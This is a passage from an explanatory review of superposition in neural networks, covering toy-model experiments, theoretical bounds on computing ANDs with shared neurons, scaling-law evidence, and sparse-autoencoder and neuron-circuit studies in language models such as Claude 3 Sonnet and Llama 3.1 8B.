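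Even the most monosemantic networks kept some neurons that responded to many features, about one per input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). This mixing has a function, since together these neurons compute a linear adjustment to the network's confidence in its output. When the task was instead to output the absolute value of each feature, monosemantic networks had lower loss than mixed ones, but a negative starting bias no longer reliably produced them. When features became so common that an input contained more of them than there were input dimensions, the monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared.

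The experiment provides only limited evidence about networks without any superposition. Its neurons are readable, but the 64 input numbers still hold 512 features, so the input is as crowded as before. The wider networks also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, but even modest removal raised the loss so much that ordinary dense networks did better for the same amount of computation.

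### Whether mixed solutions are the default

In *Superposition Without Compression*, Butterworth (2025) claimed that superposition may be the default even in networks with ample capacity, because disentangled solutions make up a tiny fraction of all the solutions with low loss. He gave a toy example and hypothesised that the same holds for larger networks. He thought people were too quick to infer from polysemantic neurons that a network has too few neurons. He described the note as "very rough Sunday musings".

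The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied that Butterworth seemed to be equating superposition with polysemanticity. Butterworth said he would read further and update the post.

The reply matters because the counting argument works well for polysemanticity but poorly for superposition. In the earlier example of two features rotated in a layer of two neurons, both features can be read perfectly at every rotation, but only four rotations align them with the neurons. Nearly all rotations therefore produce polysemantic neurons, and none produces superposition.

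Whether solutions with overlapping feature directions outnumber those without depends on the data. If two features never occur together and the output has a ReLU, any angle of 90 degrees or more between their directions lets each be read perfectly, so solutions with overlap are more numerous. If the features sometimes occur together, that advantage disappears. Butterworth's claim about superposition is therefore plausible for features that never occur together and much weaker for the rest.

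Counting solutions also leaves out how training moves among them. Jermyn and colleagues got either mixed or unmixed networks with the same loss by changing the learning rate or the starting bias, so the outcome depended on more than how common each kind of solution is. Butterworth's narrower warning, that polysemantic neurons do not prove a lack of capacity, still holds despite Bushnaq's objection, and the experiments above support it.

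### Storing examples instead of features

Overlap can also come from a shortage of data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the ReLU autoencoder on small fixed datasets, whereas earlier work had used unlimited fresh examples. There were 10,000 features, each active on 1 example in 1,000, and the hidden layer usually had two dimensions. Each example contained about ten features, and about one pair of examples in a hundred shared a feature.

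On small datasets, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing the training examples in superposition and rebuilding each one whole. Training examples are very well suited to superposition because only one is ever present at a time.

The arrangement can hold any number of examples in principle, but the hidden vectors must get much longer as examples are added. To rebuild one example without traces of its neighbours, the readout has to separate adjacent corners of the polygon. If the examples share no features, this requires hidden vectors with a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)) for T examples, which is about 1.4 for 5 examples, 46 for 30 and 500 for 100. In the trained networks, the vectors got longer as the number of examples rose to about 30, then shrank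 rapidly beyond that.

With several thousand examples, the network switched to storing features. It arranged five of them in a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. In between, the loss on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn each replicated the main pattern. In Jermyn's runs, the switch came at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody identified the reason.

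Jermyn also found that the switching point depended on how rare the features were, but not on the penalty on large weights. The results fitted a simple rule in which the network learned features once the dataset contained each one about ten times, though the fit was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

Overlap that comes from overfitting lowers the loss on the training data, so it is not accidental in Lecomte and colleagues' sense. But it contributes little to performance on new inputs, so removing it need not make a network less capable. The distinction is less clear in language models, because a fact that appears in only a few documents can be worth memorising. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account of overfitting applies to real models.

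### Telling the two kinds apart

The most direct test of whether mixing is necessary is to train networks of the same size that mix to different degrees and compare their losses on new data. If a less mixed network does equally well, the other network did not need its extra mixing. If it does worse, the evidence is weaker, because the method used to reduce the mixing may itself have disrupted training. For cases where the features are known, Shi and colleagues define a similar measure, which compares a network's reconstruction with the best reconstruction possible at the same width when all features are kept at right angles. Incidental overlap has no benefit by this measure.

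Widening a network can also help show whether its mixed neurons are accidental. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues with 1,000 features, going from 2,000 to 4,000 neurons would halve the number of mixed neurons, from about 125 to 62, without changing the loss. Going from 500 to 1,000 neurons, where the mixing is partly necessary, should also lower the loss. The comparison is harder to interpret in a language model because a wider model also learns features that the narrower one had dropped, so mixing could persist at every width as the number of features grows.

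Retraining a network from other random seeds gives only limited evidence about whether a mixed neuron is accidental. If it is, the same two features should rarely share a neuron again, with a chance of about 1 in 2,000 in a layer of 1,000 neurons. But necessary mixing can also pair different features in every run, because when many features are equally rare and equally important, it makes no difference which ones share a neuron. Retraining can show whether the total amount of mixing varies from run to run without a matching change in the loss.

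Idle neurons could be a sign of accidental mixing, and finding them needs no retraining. If each of 1,000 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about 370 neurons receive none. A layer with both mixed and idle neurons therefore had room that it did not use. One could then apply the neuron-copying idea by overwriting an idle neuron with a copy of a mixed one and training a little further. The number of neurons stays the same, so if the copies specialise and the loss does not rise, the mixing was incidental.

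Lecomte and colleagues asked whether the trained network alone contains enough information to separate the two kinds of mixed neuron. Shi and colleagues treat the share of each kind in real networks as unmeasured. The shares are hard to estimate because all of these tests need a reliable count of mixed neurons, and the features in a language model are unknown. Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds can return different features.

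## Computing with shared neurons, and its limits

A layer in a network has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. For example, it might compute "French recipe" from "French" and "recipe". A layer can store exponentially many sparse features, but for some families of tasks, the number of features it can compute grows no faster than its number of weights.

### Why storage is cheap

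In m dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is typically about 1/√m, because it is a sum of many small products with random signs, which mostly cancel. Large overlaps become exponentially rarer as m grows. A standard upper bound on the probability of an overlap above 0.1 falls tenfold with every 460 extra dimensions.

A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and roughly 5,500 dimensions are enough to keep every pair's overlap below 0.1. For a billion features, about 8,300 dimensions are enough, so a thousand times as many features take only about 50% more dimensions.

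If overlaps are at most 0.1, a layer can tell five features active at strength 1 from the inactive ones. Projecting onto an inactive feature's direction gives at most 0.5, and projecting onto an active one gives at least 0.6. More active features require smaller overlaps. Shi and colleagues report that if one linear readout has to work for every combination, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. The width still grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

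A layer that stores features this way also holds the information needed for simple combinations of them. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a layer with random feature directions must be for the AND of every pair of features to be readable. The AND is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. To read it, they project the activation vector onto the sum of the two feature directions, which gives about 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. They then apply a cut-off to separate the first case from the other two.

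For a million features with ten active at a time, their formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on the cut-off and on how strictly they count errors. These figures are rough because the formulas hold in the limit of large numbers. But each of the 500 billion ANDs has its own readout unit, so although the stored vector is small, nearly all the computation of the ANDs happens in the readout units.

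### Computing every AND with few neurons

Neurons can share this work too. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about two hand-built networks, describes a layer of six ReLU neurons that recognises eight famous athletes by first and last name. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons, and each neuron is used for four athletes. Each first or last name belonging to one of a neuron's athletes adds 1 to its input, and its bias is −1, so it fires only when it receives both a first and last name.

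"Peyton Manning" makes all three of his neurons fire, while "Peyton Ruth", which mixes two athletes' names, makes only two neurons fire. A cut-off at 2.5 firing neurons therefore separates real athletes from mixed names. Twelve neurons are enough for 64 athletes, because the number of neurons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of names.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the same idea to compute the AND of every pair of m features. The simple design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and so needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Their construction has three steps:

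1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.05. Any two features then share about 25 neurons. If both features are active, all 25 neurons fire and their average output is at least 1. If only one is active, along with an unrelated feature, a shared neuron fires only if it also connects to the unrelated feature. About 5% do, so the average is about 0.05. If neither is active but two unrelated features are, the average is about 0.0025.

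When only two or three features are active, a cut-off at one half gives the right answer for nearly every pair. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron.

The connection probability has to be low enough to keep false readings small but high enough for every pair to share several neurons. A wider layer allows a lower probability without reducing the number of shared neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸m/ε² keeps every reading within ε of its true value.

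Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic term, log₂⁸m, is about 25 billion for a million features. The simple design needs 500 billion neurons, so sharing saves a factor of 20, and at ε = 0.2 the division by ε² cancels that saving. Natural logarithms would give 1.3 billion instead of 25 billion. The proof leaves the constants open, so neither number estimates the width a real network would need. The example with 10,000 neurons suggests that a design can be much smaller if it tolerates occasional errors.

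The result also assumes that each feature has its own input coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the construction needs a width that grows as √m, up to logarithmic factors.

In a stack of such layers, each layer's small errors feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues insert layers between the computing layers to clean up these errors. They argue that a network about m^(2/3) wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then imitate a deep logical circuit of width m, as long as few of the circuit's features are active at any step. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this deep case as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

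### A floor on the number of parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how small such a network can be. Their main task is to compute an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each of two chosen input features. A single fixed architecture must be able to compute any such list, given the right parameters. They also study permutations, in which the network returns its input features in a different order.

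Their lower bound comes from counting. A parameter string of B bits can select at most 2^B different functions. Three ANDs can appear in six orders, so distinguishing those orders takes at least three bits. A list of m′ ANDs has m′! orders, and log₂(m′!) is close to m′ log₂m′ when m′ is large. For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per AND. The parameters need these bits to encode which pair of inputs goes with each output.

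The lower bound has the same order even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. In this version, Adler and Shavit count only functions that differ on many inputs, so that a few mistakes cannot make two of them look the same. They measure mistakes on m′ test inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND true. On random pairs of active features, nearly every AND would be false, so a network that always output zeros would almost always be right.

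The lower bound on width follows from the lower bound on bits. A layer that maps n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network holds on the order of n² bits, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, a network of width n can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind, so doubling the width roughly quadruples that number. Going from a million features to a billion raises the minimum width by a factor of about 39, compared with 1.5 for storage.

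Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the floor, with a width of order √m′ log m′ and about m′ log²m′ parameters. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. An averaging readout estimates the input features from the shared neurons.
2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons. Both of its inputs send a 1 to every neuron in that set, and a bias of −1 lets the neurons fire only if both inputs are active.
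3. A second averaging readout recovers the value of each AND.
4. The network packs the results into a new random code, and further ReLUs remove the small errors, so that another such block can follow.

The readouts in steps 1 and 3 have a row for every feature, but Adler and Shavit multiply these large matrices together in advance, so the running network contains only n × n matrices.

The basic form works well when each input takes part in few ANDs. Inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) of the m′ ANDs, or about 32 out of a million, cause too much interference. For these inputs, Adler and Shavit use methods closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each input has a random code that all of its ANDs reuse.

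### What the floor does not cover

The floor applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family. Adler and Shavit state that it does not limit any particular function. If it applied to the all-pairs task, which computes all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs, it would require a width that grows slightly faster than m, but Hänni and colleagues need much less. Their result is consistent with the floor because their network always computes the same ANDs in the same order, so its parameters do not have to encode a choice of ANDs or their order.

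| Task | Width, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Store m sparse features | log m |
| Compute all ANDs of m features with separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸m |
| Compute all ANDs of m features with inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | √m, times logarithmic factors |
| Compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ log m′ |

A trained language model is also a single function, so the lower bound does not apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound might extend to language models if training one architecture on different random shufflings of the same text always gave clearly different functions. The architecture would then need parameters in proportion to r log r for a text of r words. They do not prove that this condition holds.

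The floor probably matters more when more of a model's knowledge is arbitrary. Facts about which author wrote which book are much like a permutation, and the parameters have to record each one separately. A regular pattern, such as a grammar rule that applies to thousands of words, is more like the all-pairs task, and a compact set of weights could cover it.

The proof also depends on the order of the outputs. If the network only had to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, the lower bound would fall to about m′ bits when the list contains up to half of all possible pairs and some errors are allowed. It would be zero when the list contains every pair, because only one such set exists.

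Unlike the lower bound on bits, the lower bound on width also assumes a fixed depth and precision. A network with ten times as many layers has ten times as many weights at the same width, so the width could in principle be about three times smaller. Higher precision can also reduce the width needed. The post about athletes describes a second network that needs two neurons for any number of names, as long as no name belongs to two athletes. Each first name has a number and the matching last name has its negative, so a real athlete's two numbers add to zero. Any other combination gives a positive or negative sum, which one of the two neurons detects.

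This network is still subject to the lower bound on bits. It needs 64 different numbers for 64 athletes, which takes six bits per name, and the bits needed per name grow with the logarithm of the number of athletes.

The near-matching construction assumes that at most two input features are active. Adler and Shavit extend it to v active features by multiplying the width by a factor of order v2^v log m. For ten active features, v2^v is more than 10,000. Both results concern features that are either present or absent, but features in real models may be present to different degrees.

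### Whether training finds shared solutions

These constructions show what weights can do, but training might not find them. Three papers cover the most closely studied test. Stefan Heimersheim co-authored all three, and each of the later two revises the conclusions of those before it.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse input features. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons only had to supply the ReLU part. With one neuron per feature, the network could compute ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignore the other 50, for an average error of 0.083 per feature. The trained network did better, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected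 it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which are not exactly at right angles. The residual connection therefore delivered each input with small traces of the others, typically about 3% of their strength. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting these traces, which is a linear task. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole set-up is equivalent to training a plain network on

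y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the unwanted mixing.

When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing also returned to the simple solution's loss after further training without it. As they increased the mixing from zero, the loss fell until the entries of M were about 0.03 in size, then rose. They did not fully explain how the trained network works, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, the experiment with M at zero is strong evidence that the original advantage did not come from computing 100 ReLUs.

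Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the simple solution's loss was about 28 times higher. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 led to a similar solution.

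The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises large errors much more than small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the single error and 0.01 for the hundred small ones. Ignoring a feature causes large errors on that feature, while sharing neurons spreads small errors over many features.

In the trained network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed one feature's activations on another feature's neurons, the largest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested. Networks built by hand from similar codes came within about 12% of the trained network's loss. The codes resemble the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction, though the task is different and the trained network outputs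 each feature at somewhat less than its true strength.

Squared error does not always prevent sharing. In an earlier experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. A dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On sparse data, the network shared neurons among features even though the loss was a weighted squared error. Shi and colleagues describe how some neurons push an unwanted output below zero, where a ReLU on the output removes it. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has no ReLU on its output, which makes interference harder to remove. This may explain the different results, but nobody has directly compared the two designs.

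It is unclear which case is closer to a language model. The standard training loss for language models rises roughly with the square of small errors in the model's scores for the next token, but only in proportion to large ones, so in that respect it is further from the fourth power than squared error is. But language models also have nonlinear functions in every layer, which can remove interference. Testing the two designs under a language model's loss would be more informative than either existing result.

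Other small networks have learned solutions that share neurons, at least in part. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method, which gives each AND its own set of neurons, in small networks trained in the usual way. In the athlete post, a six-neuron network trained on the task had some neurons that pushed the output toward real athletes, as in the hand-built design, and others that used cancelling numbers, as in the two-neuron network.

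### Fewer neurons, but not fewer parameters

The shared designs save neurons but not parameters. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on the bits needed to describe a network's parameters holds with or without superposition, and a network without superposition can come close to it. Specifying which million ANDs to compute on a million inputs takes about 39 million bits. A network with one neuron per AND has two million nonzero input weights, and recording which inputs they connect to also takes about 39 million bits. Adler and Shavit's shared network needs about a thousand times fewer neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, but no fewer bits.

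In the all-pairs example with 10,000 neurons, sharing increases the total number of connections. The layer has about 500,000 nonzero input weights, half as many as the simple design. But a later layer that used every AND would need 25 connections for each, or about 12.5 million in total, while the simple design needs only one for each.

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel reached a similar conclusion for more general computations in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They showed how to pack many small networks into a larger one when only a few are in use at a time. How many fit depends on the total number of parameters in the small networks, not on how many neurons they have.

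The trained example closest to the all-pairs task, in *Compressed Computation* (2025), fits this pattern but does not test it. The paper limits the number of neurons but allows plenty of parameters, so its networks are far from Adler and Shavit's limits.

A network without superposition could therefore have about as many nonzero parameters as one with it, if most of its possible connections were absent. But ordinary dense layers include every possible connection. A million neurons, each connected to a million inputs, would have a trillion weights, and in the example above all but two million of them would be zero.

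## Evidence that trained language models gain from superposition

Most of the evidence from trained language models is indirect, unlike the test described earlier, which compares networks of the same size that mix features to different degrees. Some of it bears only on whether superposition is present, not on whether it improves the model's performance.

### Loss and width

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition helps explain this. They used the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and layers of 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

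In one experiment, researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. With ordinary weight decay, the network kept only the most frequent features and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. With a reversed setting that pushed each feature direction towards length 1, the network kept all the features and let them overlap, which they call strong superposition. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

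In the weak regime, a layer of width m that represents its m most frequent features perfectly has a loss proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on how quickly the frequencies fall off. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

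In the strong regime, the loss comes from interference, which depends on how much the feature directions overlap. In a model of width m, the squared overlaps between a direction of length 1 and m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. When directions spread evenly through the space, the squared overlap between any two also averages about 1/m, which is close to the floor derived earlier. Liu and colleagues argue that the ReLU and the biases reduce the resulting error without changing how it scales. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, and it did for features whose frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

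This no longer holds when the frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly perpendicular, and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more. In the strong regime, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), but they did not derive this rule.

The table gives the fall in loss that these rules imply when the width doubles.

| Frequency exponent α | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
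|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 1.9 | 46% | 71% |

### The comparison with language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to that vector. After the last layer, an output head multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per token, which gives a score for every possible next token.

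Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and the rows of the unembedding matrix as their directions. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width, and token frequencies followed a power law with exponent α close to 1. At that value, loss is predicted to barely fall with width under weak superposition, but to fall as 1/m under strong superposition.

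They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted it as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a. The constant, which varies with the text and the model family, is there because no model can predict text perfectly. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also combined published figures for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, and obtained 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below 1, by more than the stated error, but far from the weak regime's prediction for α close to 1.

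The agreement is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses as evidence that superposition makes language models better.

The overlap measurement could hardly have come out very differently, because the rows for 50,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. Random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement still rules out rows that cluster tightly together. It covers only the output head, and Shi and colleagues note that they did not analyze the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens.

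The choice of tokens as features also matters, because the weak regime can produce an exponent of 0.9 too if the features that limit the loss have frequencies with α around 1.9. Nobody knows the frequencies of the features inside these models. If they fall off much more steeply than token frequencies do, the observed exponent is compatible with no superposition.

The wider Chinchilla models are also deeper. Their number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, so a model twice as wide has almost six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers rather than from representation. They expect this part to fall with size in a similar way, but they do not know its form.

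They also did not change the amount of superposition in any language model. They suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and they cite nGPT, an architecture that performed better and trained faster with hidden states and rows of weights kept at length 1. They consider this constraint similar to their own reversed weight decay, but nGPT also changes many other aspects of training. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation, sample efficiency or parameter efficiency.

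### Groups of neurons and single neurons

An earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), looked for superposition in neurons. It trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a labelled property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries most of the information about the property. If it takes several neurons, the property may be spread across them.

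They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupations of named people. They studied the MLP layers, in which each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector on its own.)

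Their clearest evidence of superposition came from compound words such as "social security". In early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but a few together did. The hand-built network that recognises athletes from overlapping sets of neurons works on the same principle.

Features for compound words should also interfere least when they share neurons. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features for different phrases are never active at the same position. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even if only a tiny fraction of them are worth recognising, they far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

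Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models represented properties with fewer neurons on average. As the models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer properties, and many did not change or changed with no clear pattern.

They also concluded from the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers has substantially more superposition than the rest. In toy models, the natural way to implement superposition uses large input weights and negative biases, and the early layers showed this pattern. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues the monosemantic neurons had negative biases.

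Gurnee and colleagues describe limits of their method. A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to label. A neuron that responds to all French text will appear imprecise when probed for French nouns, even if it is perfectly monosemantic. They thought these methods could not show conclusively that a neuron is monosemantic. Their results make it likely that early layers share neurons between phrases, but do not establish how much worse the models would predict text if each phrase had its own neuron.

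### Counting features with autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way to count the features in a layer. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 production model. Each unit of an autoencoder, called a latent, has a direction that may be one of the model's features.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
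|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 of the sparse autoencoders' latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Many latents had recognisable meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their activity changed the model's output in ways that matched those meanings.

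Anthropic did not publish the model's size. Even if the residual stream had 10,000 dimensions, 11.7 million live latents would be more than 1,000 per dimension. If each latent were a separate feature of the model, there would be no doubt that the model uses superposition.

But the researchers chose the dictionary size, together with the number of training steps, to get the lowest loss within a given compute budget. The number of live latents was still rising at the largest size, so it had not settled at a value that could be the model's number of features. It could be too high, since a larger dictionary can split one feature among several latents, or too low, since a latent that is active once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

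An autoencoder will also produce a large dictionary from data that contain no superposition. Suppose a layer represents a single angle as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder with 100 latents and a strict limit on how many are active can cover the circle with 100 directions, each active over a small arc and easy to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says more generally that these methods can recover interpretable features when there is no superposition, and it treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

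### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether an autoencoder that scores well has found the right directions. They began with synthetic activations that had 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features in random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four standard types of autoencoder on these, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

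When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 features. A match meant a cosine similarity (the overlap between directions of length 1) above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

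They then made some features far more common than others, as they probably are in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The synthetic data have 20 active features, compared with about 12 for a layer of this size under the limit of order m/log d given earlier for one kind of readout, ignoring constants. Features in real layers may be easier to find. Still, TopK's success when features had equal frequencies shows that the activations contained enough information to find them. The other autoencoders explained most of the variance without finding the features.

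For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. One version kept each latent's direction fixed at its random starting value. Another let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting value at 0.8 or more. A third kept the weights that determine when each latent is active at their random starting values. They trained the autoencoders on activations from two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension.

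| Measure | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description in words predicts a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores therefore provide little evidence that a given set of directions is the one the model uses. If nearly random directions also get sensible descriptions, finding millions of latents with sensible descriptions does not show that a model has millions of features.

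The version that let the latents' directions move somewhat was a milder handicap than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically overlap by only 0.02, so a latent can move from almost no overlap with a feature to an overlap of about 0.6, which makes its direction partly learned. The version with completely fixed directions is a stricter control, and the fully trained autoencoders did reconstruct the activations better.

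### An entropy-based count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to avoid dependence on dictionary size by weighting each latent by how much the network uses it. They add up a latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives a share pᵢ for each latent, and the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

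where the exponent is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as more features than the layer can hold without interference.

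In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It stayed at or below 1 in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, probably because the inputs to those tasks are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, it was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that superposition is greatest in the early layers.

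Rare features have very little effect on this measure, however. Suppose that 500 common features account for 99% of the activation in equal shares, and a million rare ones share the remaining 1%. The rare features raise F only from 500 to about 570, though giving every feature a perpendicular direction would take more than a million dimensions. The compression argument depends mostly on such rare features, so a low F is weak evidence against superposition, and F is a poor estimate of the width needed to remove it.

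Bereska and colleagues rely on an autoencoder to supply the latents, so any error in its directions affects the count. They found that the measure converged as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was suitable.

### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers have asked whether the field gave up on individual neurons too early. If a few neurons can account for a behaviour, a model's computation may be less tangled than the superposition hypothesis suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

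Their main task was subject-verb agreement. The model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and has to prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to rank neurons by their estimated contribution to this preference, and selected the highest-ranked neurons as a circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. In one test, they replaced all other activations of the same kind with their averages, which should preserve the model's preference if the circuit is good. In the other, they replaced the circuit's own activations instead, which should remove the preference.

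About 200 neurons were enough to come close to a perfect result on both tests, out of about 459,000 MLP neurons in the whole model. Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues identify two reasons:

- Earlier work measured the output of the MLP layer after it had been mixed back into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Measuring the neurons just before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
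- The usual method for estimating each unit's contribution is noisy in deep models. A newer method, which replaces the nonlinear functions with linear approximations when it traces contributions backwards, closed the remaining gap.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The tracing selected 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 that had informative descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activity changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

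These results weaken one common argument for superposition, that neurons are too mixed to be useful units of analysis. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs, such as MLP layers in which one set of values multiplies another, may favour sparse neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites their work as evidence that the large number of neurons in MLP layers makes their representations easier to interpret.

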